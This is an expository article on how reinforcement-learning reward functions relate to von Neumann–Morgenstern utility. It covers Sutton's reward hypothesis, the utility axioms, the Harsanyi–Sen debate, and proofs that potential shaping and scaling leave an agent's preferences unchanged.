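# Reward functions and von Neumann–Morgenstern utility: uniqueness, axioms for the reward hypothesis, and the meaning of reward magnitudes

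## Rewards, returns and the reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, and the reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers. A designer who wants the agent to do something usually has to express that goal through the reward function. Decision theory has an older, similar tool called a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory, a rational agent picks the gamble with the highest expected utility.

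Utility functions and reward functions both express a goal as numbers, and an agent then maximises an expectation. A utility function assigns a number to a whole outcome, such as an entire course of events, while a reward function assigns one to each step. Most questions about what a reward function means, and how many reward functions mean the same thing, come from this difference.

### The Markov decision process

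The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states and a set of actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, it moves to state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). A start distribution μ gives the probability of each initial state. The reward function R assigns a number R(s,a,s') to each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how quickly later rewards lose weight.

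In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the present state and action. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the latest transition, not on how the agent came to be there. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defends this restriction partly by noting that psychology, biology and economics also treat reward as the immediate worth of a state of affairs. It adds that the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, so a reward that depends on the whole past may be hopeless to learn from.

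A trajectory is an infinite sequence of states and actions, τ = s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, and so on. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

G(τ) = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

If γ is below 1 and no reward exceeds some number M in absolute value, the infinite sum converges and the return is at most M/(1 − γ) in absolute value. The same formula covers tasks that end, such as a game of chess, if the modeller adds an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where every reward is 0.

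A policy π is a rule for acting: π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The value function of a policy gives the expected return from each state,

V^π(s) = E[G(τ) | s₀ = s, actions chosen by π],

and it satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation, because a return is the first reward plus γ times the return from the next state onward:

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γV^π(s')].

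Averaging the value over the start distribution gives a single number for the whole policy, its expected return:

J(π) = Σₛ μ(s) V^π(s).

The policy order ranks all policies by J, so π₁ is at least as good as π₂ exactly when J(π₁) ≥ J(π₂). Another common comparison requires π₁ to do at least as well as π₂ from every state. That leaves many pairs unranked, since one policy may do better from one state and worse from another. The policy order ranks every pair, but it does not depend on what a policy would do in states that the agent never reaches. In a finite MDP with γ below 1, some policy is best from every state, and this policy is also at the top of the policy order.

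### Safe and Risky

A small MDP illustrates these definitions. The agent starts in s₀, the only state where it has a choice, and can take the action Safe or Risky. Safe leads to state a. Risky leads to state b or state c, with probability 1/2 each. The reward for the first step is always 0. The reward for leaving a is 4, for leaving b is 10, and for leaving c is 0. Each of these moves ends in an absorbing state where the reward is 0. The discount factor is 1/2.

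| Trajectory | Rewards | Return | Probability under Safe | Probability under Risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| through a | 0, 4, 0, 0, … | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| through b | 0, 10, 0, 0, … | 5 | 0 | 1/2 |
| through c | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The reward comes on the second step, so the discount halves it, and rewards of 4, 10 and 0 become returns of 2, 5 and 0. Safe has an expected return of 2. Risky has an expected return of ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5, so it is the better policy. An agent that takes Risky with probability q has an expected return of 2 + q/2, so a policy in this MDP ranks higher the more likely it is to take Risky.

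Risky ranks higher even though it yields nothing half the time, because ranking policies by expected return ignores the spread of returns. An agent that does this is risk-neutral with respect to return. Someone may prefer the certain 2 without making an arithmetical mistake, but these rewards, used in this way, do not represent that preference.

### Sutton's hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that rewards of this kind can represent every goal. His reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...". A scalar is a single number.

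*Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha's account of a conference session at which Sutton discussed the idea, dates the hypothesis to 2004. Sutton shares the credit with Michael Littman, whom *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) cites alongside him. Bowling and colleagues' conference slides also put both names under the quotation. Sutton and Andrew Barto repeated the sentence almost word for word in the 2018 edition of their textbook, and *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) quotes that version. Since then, a good deal of work has started from the sentence and tried to prove, refute or qualify it.

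The similarly named "reward is enough" hypothesis of David Silver and colleagues (2021) proposes that all the abilities of intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Sutton's hypothesis is about goals, and one could accept it without accepting Silver's. Bowling and colleagues consider Sutton's hypothesis alongside John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Under that definition, if every goal is a matter of maximising reward, solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building AI.

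It is debatable how literally to take Sutton's sentence. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call the reward hypothesis one of the field's dogmas, but they qualify the label because they think Sutton meant the hypothesis to organise thinking about goals, as the expected utility hypothesis had done earlier. They also compare its role to that of the Church–Turing thesis in computer science, a commitment that researchers adopt before the science starts.

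Several phrases in the hypothesis must be made more precise before it can be proved or refuted. "Cumulative sum" does not specify whether later rewards count for less. Bowling and colleagues allow a discount that varies from transition to transition, so that one formula covers total, discounted and average reward. "Received" is also ambiguous, because the agent might be able to compute the reward from its own observations, or an outside designer might supply it. They treat both cases, which they call subjective and objective goals. Most of the disagreement, however, is over the phrase "goals and purposes".

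### A puzzle about free constants

If an agent's preferences over lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, they determine its utility function u up to a positive affine transformation. The functions whose expected values represent the same preferences are exactly those of the form au + b with a > 0, so the unit and zero of the utility scale can be chosen freely.

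The Safe and Risky problem has three outcomes, the trajectories through a, b and c. Their utilities have two free constants, so the agent's preferences determine only one number. This is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting a for certain and a gamble that gives b with probability p and c otherwise. If the returns for a, b and c are 2, 5 and 0, then p is 2/5, because the gamble's expected return is 2/5 × 5 = 2, the same as the return for a.

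Now count the freedom in the rewards. Leave the absorbing state at 0. Six numbers remain: a reward for entering each of a, b and c, and a reward for leaving each of them. Risky is the best policy whenever

½ in(b) + ½ in(c) + ¼ out(b) + ¼ out(c) > in(a) + ½ out(a),

where "in" and "out" stand for the rewards on entering and on leaving. With the original numbers this reads 2.5 > 2. One inequality on six numbers is a weak condition, and it permits changes that look nothing like a new unit and a new zero:

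- Pay 1 on entering a, and cut the reward for leaving it from 4 to 2. The return through a is 1 + ½ × 2 = 2, as before.
- Pay 3 on entering b and charge 3 on entering c. The returns become 8 and −3, and the expected return of Risky is still 2.5.
- Raise the reward for leaving b from 10 to 100. Risky now has an expected return of 25, and remains the best policy.

Moving reward from leaving state a to entering it is an example of potential shaping. Andrew Ng and colleagues worked out this family of changes by asking which additions to a reward leave the optimal policy unchanged. Larger MDPs have many more transitions, so they have more room for such changes.

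A utility function has only two free constants, while a reward function seems to have nearly unlimited freedom, though both are supposed to encode what an agent wants. This is partly because a return is a sum, and different step-by-step rewards can add up to the same total, as when the reward for leaving a is moved to entering it. The other two changes do alter returns. If the reward for leaving b is 100, the trajectory through b has a return of 50, and the probability of b that the agent values as much as a for certain drops from 2/5 to 1/25. An agent with this reward function has different preferences over lotteries, and it looks like the same agent only because the MDP never offers it the gamble that would reveal the difference. Whether the two reward functions "mean the same" therefore depends on what one takes the goal to be.

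### What a goal could be

In everyday use, a goal is something to accomplish. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* points out that reinforcement learning researchers use the word this way, for goals such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator, but also in a technical sense, in which the goal is always to maximise return. Formal work requires a more precise definition than either, and researchers have tried at least three.

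The least demanding way to specify a goal is to name one deterministic policy that the agent should follow, with actions that depend only on the current state. Sutton's hypothesis is then true, and *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) contains a one-line proof: give a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes, and −1 otherwise. In the example, if the forced moves that follow count as correct, Risky would have a return of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 and Safe would have a return of −1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 0, so the right policy has the higher return. But the trajectories through b and c now have the same return, so the rewards don't indicate that ending up in b is any better than ending up in c. The designer also has to know the right policy beforehand, because the reward only encodes it.

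A ranking of policies contains more information than a statement of which behaviour is best. Abel, Dabney and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known grid world, four squares by three, in which one square is the destination and another is on fire. "Reach the destination as fast as possible" identifies the best behaviour but doesn't rank the rest, so by that standard an agent that walks straight into the fire does no worse than one that stands still. Designers normally care about the difference, partly because learning agents spend much of their time behaving suboptimally. Abel, Dabney and colleagues formalise the ranking as a partial order on deterministic policies. A reward function expresses this order if the policies' expected returns from the start state follow it. They prove that for some of these orders, no Markov reward function does so.

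Two reward functions that rank policies identically in one environment can rank them differently in another. In the Safe and Risky problem, raising the reward for leaving b from 10 to 100 does not change the order of policies, because choosing Risky more often is better under both rewards. But suppose the chance of reaching b by the Risky action falls from 1/2 to 3/10. Risky is then worth 1.5 under the original rewards, which is less than Safe, and 15 under the altered rewards, which is much more than Safe.

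Ranking the trajectories themselves, which Abel, Dabney and colleagues also consider as a type of task, does not avoid this problem. When chance is involved, the choice also depends on how much better one trajectory is than another. The ranking "b is better than a, and a is better than c" fits returns of 5, 2 and 0 for b, a and c, which favour Risky by 2.5 to 2, but it also fits returns of 3, 2 and 0, which favour Safe by 2 to 1.5.

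Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference over lotteries, which are probability distributions over histories. A history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. The preference ranks every such distribution, including those that no policy could produce, and it does not refer to the environment. An environment and a policy together generate a distribution over histories of each length n, and one policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onward, its distribution is always at least as good. They prefer this account partly because they are dissatisfied with goals defined by behaviour. If the goal is already a policy, or an ordering of policies, they see little left for an intelligent agent to compute beyond carrying out the policy or writing it in another form.

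According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whether Sutton's hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". The hypothesis holds trivially if a goal is a single deterministic policy, but fails in some cases if a goal is an ordering of policies. For preferences over lotteries, *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) summarises a result by Bowling and colleagues: a Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. The fifth axiom governs how a preference changes when the same transition comes before both prospects. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* bases its conclusion on multi-objective, risk-averse and modal tasks, for which it proves that no scalar Markov reward exists. This is compatible with the conditional result, because a universal claim about goals is false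 if some reasonable goals break the axioms, but a designer whose goal satisfies them can still use a reward.

Of the candidates, preferences over lotteries also require the most from a designer. A designer who writes down 4, 10 and 0 may have meant only that the agent should take Risky. But if the resulting returns are read as utilities, the designer must also hold that a 2/5 chance of b is exactly as good as a for certain.

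## What a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility fixes and leaves free

A designer who considers a 2/5 chance of b exactly as good as getting a for certain has a preference about lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 proof includes a method for turning such preferences into numerical utilities. The method shows which features of the numbers are determined by the agent's preferences and which are chosen by whoever assigns the numbers.

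### The four axioms

L ≽ M means that the agent finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M, L ≻ M means that it finds L strictly better, and L ~ M means that it is indifferent between them. The mixture pL + (1 − p)M is the lottery that gives L with probability p and M otherwise.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L. Someone with job offers in Oslo and Lima may prefer either one or be indifferent, but may not find them incomparable.
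- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as juice, likes tea at least as much as juice.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then for some probability p, pL + (1 − p)N ~ M. Suppose someone prefers a week in the mountains to a week at home, and a week at home to a broken leg. At some exact risk of a broken leg, the trip and the week at home are equally good.
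- Independence: L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every N and every p above 0. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers "apple on heads, orange on tails" to "banana on heads, orange on tails", because the orange is the same in both.

People dispute all four. An agent with several competing aims may break completeness, for example, and some ways of avoiding risk break independence.

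### The theorem and the construction

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and let L(x) be the probability of outcome x under L. The preference satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σₓ L(x)u(x) ≥ Σₓ M(x)u(x).

By the theorem's uniqueness clause, the only other functions with this property are the positive affine transformations of u.

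Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) give Herstein and Milnor's 1953 version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which uses a much weaker independence axiom: if L ~ M, then a fifty-fifty mixture of L with N is as good as a fifty-fifty mixture of M with N. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves the utility function's existence and uniqueness in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks each step.

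The construction works as follows for the three trajectories of the Safe and Risky problem.

1. Find the best and the worst outcome. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that they exist. Here they are b and c.
2. Give the best outcome utility 1 and the worst utility 0.
3. For each other outcome x, find the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between x for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. By continuity there is such a p. By independence there is only one, because a higher chance of the best outcome is always better. Set u(x) = p. For a, this gives 0.4.
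4. To evaluate a lottery, replace each outcome in it with the equally good gamble from step 3. By independence, the replacement leaves the lottery exactly as good as before. What remains is a gamble between b and c, and the total probability of b is Σₓ L(x)u(x).

When the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, a lottery's expected utility is the probability of the best outcome in an equally good gamble between the best and the worst. If *a* has utility 0.4, *b* is the best outcome and *c* is the worst, then a lottery that gives *a* with probability 1/2, and *b* and *c* with probability 1/4 each, has expected utility ½ × 0.4 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.45. The agent therefore prefers this lottery to getting *a* for certain.

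The only arbitrary step is the choice of 1 and 0. Suppose someone chooses t for the best outcome and w for the worst, with t greater than w. Since a is exactly as good as a 0.4 chance of b, its utility has to be

0.4t + 0.6w = w + 0.4(t − w).

With t = 5 and w = 0, this is 2, which gives the returns in the original example. Choosing other values of t and w multiplies the 0-to-1 scale by t − w and adds w, which is a positive affine transformation.

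In *Expected Utility*, Denti (2015) proves that any two outcomes can serve as the reference points, provided the agent prefers one to the other. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a and a lottery that gives b with probability 0.4 and c otherwise. If a has utility 1 and c has 0, then 1 = 0.4u(b), so b has utility 2.5. If v is another utility for the same preferences and x ≻ y, the multiplier that converts u into v is [v(x) − v(y)] / [u(x) − u(y)]. The added constant is v(x) minus the multiplier times u(x), and using y instead of x gives the same value.

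### What a change of scale preserves

The table gives the same preferences on three scales. Multiplying the second scale by 2 and subtracting 6 gives the last one.

| | 0-to-1 scale | Returns | Returns × 2 − 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of b | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Utility of a | 0.4 | 2 | −2 |
| Utility of c | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| (u(a) − u(c)) / (u(b) − u(c)) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| u(b) / u(a) | 2.5 | 2.5 | −2 |

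The ratio of two utility differences is the same on every scale, because the added constant cancels in each difference and the multiplier cancels in the ratio. The zero point, the sign of a utility and the ratio of two utilities can change with the scale. The utility of a is negative on the last scale, but rescaling doesn't change how the agent regards a. Nor can we conclude from a ratio of utilities that b is "two and a half times as good" as a.

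Temperature works the same way. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals a rise from 20 to 30, and the two rises are also equal in Fahrenheit, but 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10. Von Neumann and Morgenstern made this comparison themselves, in a passage quoted in Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. They wrote that temperature was at first only an ordering of hotter and colder, and became a more definite quantity as thermometry developed.

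### What a difference in utility means

Since ratios of differences don't depend on the scale, it should be possible to state a comparison of differences without any numbers. Take any four outcomes A, B, C and D, and suppose A beats B by as much as C beats D:

u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D).

Moving the negative terms across and halving both sides gives

½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C).

Each side is now the expected utility of a coin toss, so the equation holds exactly when

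½A + ½D ~ ½B + ½C.

Every step also works in reverse, and with "at least as much" in place of "as much". Comparing two utility differences is therefore equivalent to comparing two fifty-fifty gambles by preference.

In the Safe and Risky problem, b exceeds a by 3 and a exceeds c by 2. If A is b, B and C are both a, and D is c, then "b exceeds a by more than a exceeds c" means that a fifty-fifty gamble between b and c is better than a for certain, so Risky is preferred to Safe. If the returns of b, a and c were instead 3, 2 and 0, the differences would be 1 and 2, and Safe would be preferred.

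### Do the differences measure strength of desire?

The theorem doesn't establish that the agent wants the step from a to b one and a half times as strongly as the step from c to a. One agent might feel that a lies only a fifth of the way up from c to b but dislike gambling, while another feels that a lies two fifths of the way up and doesn't mind gambling. They may both be indifferent between a for certain and a gamble with a 2/5 chance of b and a 3/5 chance of c, in which case they have the same von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

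According to Quiggin's *Expected utility* (2002), von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the cardinal nature of their utility had any normative significance, and most advocates of the theory agreed. Quiggin also cites Leonard Savage's 1954 warning against confusing this utility with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations". In the same year, Daniel Ellsberg explained how the new "measurable utility" differed from what earlier economists had meant by the term. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in *Games and Decisions* (1957), listed as a fallacy the inference that an agent prefers one change to another because its utility difference is larger.

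The economist John Harsanyi needed the stronger reading for an argument in ethics. Suppose lotteries are ranked by how good they are for each person and by how good they are overall, and all these rankings satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Suppose also that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and strictly better overall if it is also strictly better for someone. Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem then shows that a sum of the individuals' utilities, on suitably chosen scales, represents the overall ranking. Harsanyi took this as a proof of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount that the result was first acclaimed as a pathbreaking contribution to social ethics, and that critics later questioned its relevance.

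The leading critic, the economist Amartya Sen, grants in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* that overall good is a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities if the axioms hold, but denies that these utilities have to be the numbers people mean when they talk about welfare. His example has two societies, x and y, of two people each, and an observer who judges how well off each person is.

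| | Welfare, as the observer judges it | Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility |
|---|---|---|
| Better-off person in y | 10 | 10 |
| Better-off person in x | 5 | 7 |
| Worse-off person in x | 2 | 4 |
| Worse-off person in y | 0 | 0 |

The observer recommends x because it is more equal, although total welfare is 7 in x and 10 in y. The observer's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities come from choices between lotteries over whose position to occupy, and they already reflect this concern for equality. They sum to 11 in x and 10 in y. The welfare and utility scales rank the four positions identically but order the gaps between them differently. The observer judges the welfare step from 5 to 10 to be larger than the step from 0 to 2, but the same steps in utility are 3 and 4.

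Harsanyi replied that this was only a change of vocabulary. In his view, if a person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility represents their interests whenever someone evaluates a policy, there is no point in refusing to call it welfare. He dismissed the refusal as a "camouflage operation".

The economist John Weymark later formalized Sen's objection. The uniqueness clause applies only to functions whose averages rank the lotteries. Without that requirement, any increasing function of expected utility represents the preference equally well. In the running example, squaring the expected utilities gives Safe 4 and Risky 6.25 and leaves the ranking of all lotteries unchanged, but the gap between a and b becomes 21 and the gap between c and a only 4. The preference gives no reason to regard the unsquared numbers as the true amounts of welfare.

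The philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse answered by appealing to measurement theory. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that one of their proposals identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not think it gives a compelling ethical reason to treat utility as cardinal. Another proposal, by Broome alone, adds the disputed relation of strength of preference to the axioms.

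Greaves defends Harsanyi by asking what the independent scale of welfare could be. People agree on which of two cubic boxes is bigger, but in ordinary usage "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, the face area or the volume. She suggests that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to make it precise. She knows of only three ways to fix the scale without gambles. One could count the smallest distinguishable steps in happiness, adopt whatever physical quantity in the brain underlies happiness, or require well-being to be a sum of separate components such as health and education. Each depends on assumptions that are doubtful or unsettled.

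If Greaves is right, Sen can't accuse Harsanyi of measuring the wrong thing. But her defence links utility to welfare by stipulation, and an observer can't learn from a stipulation how intensely an agent wants something. Both sides accept that differences in utility describe choices between gambles. Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish this technical dispute from the older ethical objections to utilitarianism. They also emphasise that Harsanyi's theorems don't extend well to Savage's version of decision theory, which most economists treat as standard.

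### Comparing two agents

Each agent's utility has its own free unit and zero, so two agents' preferences don't determine how their utilities compare. Suppose Ann's utilities for b, a and c are 5, 2 and 0, and Raj's are 0, 1 and 2. The sums are 5, 3 and 2, so b has the largest total. Multiplying Raj's utilities by 10 leaves his preferences unchanged, but the sums become 5, 12 and 20, so c has the largest total. Adding 100 to all of his utilities would make him look better off than Ann in every outcome.

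Adding utilities across people requires a common unit, and comparing who is better off also requires a common zero. A popular approach is to set each person's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1. The sums for a, b and c are then 0.9, 1 and 1, so b and c tie. This rule assumes that the difference between the best and worst outcomes matters equally to everyone, which is false if Ann could lose her house and Raj could lose only a pen.

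The same gap affects Harsanyi's conclusion. Weymark's 1991 chapter, *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (Weymark 2012), describes Harsanyi's results as supporting "weighted utilitarian" rules, in which one person's well-being may count for more than another's. Greaves accepts this criticism but rejects the other one. In Harsanyi's second argument, the Impartial Observer Theorem, an imagined observer has an equal chance of being each member of society. The observer's preferences over such lotteries put everyone on one scale, but the comparison then depends on that observer's judgement.

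One could also choose the scales so that equal gains in utility have equal social importance. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, calls this route to utilitarianism uncontroversial mainly because it "says so little". He describes a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. If the utilities describe how the two people actually fare, dividing a fixed income to maximise their sum gives the disabled person less. Someone who thinks the disabled person should have priority can rescale the utilities until maximising the sum gives that result, but the scale then only reflects a moral judgement made beforehand.

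## Which reward functions represent the same preferences

An agent that ranks lotteries over trajectories by expected return satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the return G is its utility function. Any other utility function for the same preferences has the form mG − k, where m is positive and k is any number. A designer specifies rewards for single steps, and these determine the returns. A change to the rewards therefore preserves the agent's preferences exactly when it turns every return G into mG − k, with the same m and k for all trajectories.

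Doubling every reward doubles every return, so the multiplier is easy to handle. The constant is harder because many different changes to the rewards subtract the same k from every return. When k is 0, these changes alter the rewards but leave every return unchanged.

### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999. A potential Φ assigns a number Φ(s) to each state, and the designer adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s':

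R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Over the first n steps of a trajectory, the added terms come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the same happens at every later state. Only the two ends remain, γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). In a finite MDP Φ is bounded, so the first of these shrinks to 0 as n grows, and the return of the whole trajectory becomes

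G'(τ) = G(τ) − Φ(s₀).

Shaping therefore changes a return by an amount that depends only on where the trajectory starts. The table shows the effect of shaping in the Safe and Risky problem, where γ is 1/2.

| Potential (0 elsewhere) | Rewards for entering a, b, c | Rewards for leaving a, b, c | Returns through a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 10, 0 | 2, 5, 0 |
| Φ(a) = 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 10, 0 | 2, 5, 0 |
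| Φ(s₀) = −1 | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 10, 0 | 3, 6, 1 |
| both | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 10, 0 | 3, 6, 1 |

Setting Φ(a) = 2 adds ½ × 2 = 1 on entering a and subtracts 2 on leaving it, as in the earlier example of moving reward to the first step. Setting Φ(s₀) = −1 adds 1 to the first reward, so every return rises by 1. In both cases the agent is still indifferent between a for certain and a 2/5 chance of b. In a task without terminal states, adding the same number x to every reward is also potential shaping, with Φ(s) = −x/(1 − γ) in every state.

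Φ has to be 0 at terminal states because many programs stop adding rewards when an episode ends, which leaves the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) in the total. Suppose Safe and Risky led to different terminal states, and the designer set Φ to 8 at the one after Safe. Safe's total would rise by ¼ × 8 = 2, from 2 to 4, and exceed Risky's 2.5.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) develop the physics analogy behind the word "potential" in *Calculus on MDPs*. The energy needed to lift a weight from one shelf to another depends on the heights of the shelves, not on the route between them. Similarly, the total shaping reward along a trajectory of a given length depends only on its first and last states. They also prove a converse. If, for every state, all infinite trajectories starting there have the same return, then the reward function consists only of shaping terms.

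### What preferences over trajectories determine

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that potential shaping accounts for nearly all of the freedom in the rewards. They consider trajectories that begin in an initial state and contain only transitions with positive probability. A transition that appears in some such trajectory is reachable. Two of their theorems concern the return as a utility:

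- If two reward functions give each of these trajectories the same return, they differ only by potential shaping with Φ = 0 at every initial state, and in the rewards on unreachable transitions (Theorem 3.7).
- If two reward functions rank all lotteries over these trajectories in the same way, they differ only by positive scaling, k-initial potential shaping and the rewards on unreachable transitions (Theorem 3.12). Potential shaping is k-initial if Φ has the same value k at every initial state.

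In the running example, the reward for arriving in b after taking Safe could be a million without any effect, because Safe never leads to b. The example has only one initial state, so every Φ is k-initial there.

The proof recovers Φ from the two sets of returns. Suppose G' = G − k for every possible trajectory from an initial state. Take a reachable state s, a fragment ζ of length n that leads from an initial state to s, and any trajectory ξ that continues from s. The return of the combined trajectory is G(ζ) + γⁿG(ξ) under the first reward function and G'(ζ) + γⁿG'(ξ) under the second. The two totals differ by k, so

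G(ξ) − G'(ξ) = [k − G(ζ) + G'(ζ)] / γⁿ.

The right-hand side does not depend on ξ, so the difference between the two returns is the same for every continuation from s. This difference is Φ(s). At an initial state, the fragment ζ can be empty, which gives Φ(s) = k.

It remains to check that this Φ gives the right rewards. Let ξ begin with the transition from s to s' and go on with ξ'. The reward on the first step is the return of ξ minus γ times the return of ξ', so

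R'(s,a,s') = G'(ξ) − γG'(ξ') = [G(ξ) − Φ(s)] − γ[G(ξ') − Φ(s')] = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

In the second row of the table, for example, the fragment from s₀ to a has a return of 0 under the original rewards and 1 under the new ones. Its length is 1 and k is 0, so the formula gives Φ(a) = (0 − 0 + 1)/½ = 2, which is the potential used to compute the row.

For lotteries, Skalse and colleagues combine this argument with the uniqueness clause of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. If two reward functions rank all lotteries alike, their returns must be related by G' = mG − k. Multiplying the rewards by m multiplies the returns by m, and k-initial shaping subtracts k. Skalse and colleagues rely on Peter Fishburn's extension of the theorem (1970) because von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof covers only finitely many outcomes, while an MDP usually has infinitely many trajectories.

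The theorem assumes that the agent can compare every lottery over these trajectories, including those that no policy could produce. In the Safe and Risky problem, no policy gives b with probability 2/5 and c with probability 3/5. Watching the agent act would not be enough to learn the reward function up to these changes, so an observer would have to ask about such lotteries.

### One unit, and a zero for every state

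A utility function for trajectories has one arbitrary zero, but the matching reward function has a free number Φ(s) for every state. This is because each state starts its own set of continuations, whose returns can be measured from their own zero. Subtracting Φ(s) from all the returns that start at s moves that zero without changing which continuation is better or how the gaps between their returns compare. The reward for moving from s to s' must then change by γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to account for the difference between the two states' zeros.

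The unit can't vary from state to state in the same way, because the agent has to compare trajectories through different states. Multiplying only the reward for leaving b by ten, for example, changes the agent's preferences between gambles.

In the example, the designer chooses six rewards, and five numbers can vary among equivalent reward functions: Φ(s₀), Φ(a), Φ(b), Φ(c) and the multiplier m. The one remaining number is the indifference probability, 2/5. The preferences contain as much information as before. The rewards have more free constants because they also specify when the agent receives each part of the return, which the preferences don't determine.

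An employer who pays part of a wage in advance and later deducts it with interest does the same thing. At γ = 1/2, an advance of 1 requires a deduction of 2 on the next step. If several transitions lead out of a, the deduction must apply to all of them. Suppose one has reward 4 and another has reward 6. Adding 1 to the reward for reaching a then means reducing these to 2 and 4. Reducing only the first would raise the return of the trajectory through the second from 3 to 4. We can therefore choose one number freely for each state, but not one for each transition.

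A convention can remove this freedom. Jenner and colleagues show that, for a finite MDP, every family of reward functions related by potential shaping has exactly one member in which the weighted sum of rewards for transitions out of each state equals γ times the weighted sum for transitions into it. The user chooses the weights. With equal weights, the rewards in the running example become −4/15, 32/15 and −28/15 for entering a, b and c, and half those amounts for leaving them. The returns are −1/3, 8/3 and −7/3, which are the original returns minus 7/3. This member also has the smallest sum of squared rewards in its family. It is convenient for comparing two reward functions, but it describes what the agent wants no better than the other members do.

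### The order of policies

An agent can make fewer comparisons between policies than between lotteries. Skalse and Abate (2023) show in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in a finite MDP whose states are all reachable, two reward functions order all policies the same way if and only if they differ only by a combination of positive scaling, potential shaping with any Φ, and S'-redistribution. S'-redistribution changes rewards across successor states while keeping the expected reward of each state-action pair the same.

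The proof begins by rewriting the expected return. Let d(s,a) be the discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, which is the sum over all steps t of γᵗ times the probability of being in s and taking a at step t. Let r(s,a) be the expected reward for taking a in s. Then

J(π) = Σ d(s,a) r(s,a),

with the sum over all pairs of states and actions. If the agent takes Risky with probability q, it visits a with discounted frequency ½(1 − q), and b and c with ¼q each. Its expected return is ½(1 − q) × 4 + ¼q × 10 = 2 + q/2, as before.

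For every policy, the frequencies add up to 1/(1 − γ). Multiplied by 1 − γ, they are probabilities, so a policy amounts to a lottery over state-action pairs with utility r/(1 − γ). The rest of the argument resembles the uniqueness part of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. If a policy gives every action positive probability, its frequencies can be changed slightly in any direction the MDP allows. Among these policies, those with the same expected return form parallel flat slices, because expected return is linear in the frequencies. Two reward functions that order policies the same way have the same slices in the same order, so the expected return under one is a positive affine transformation of the expected return under the other.

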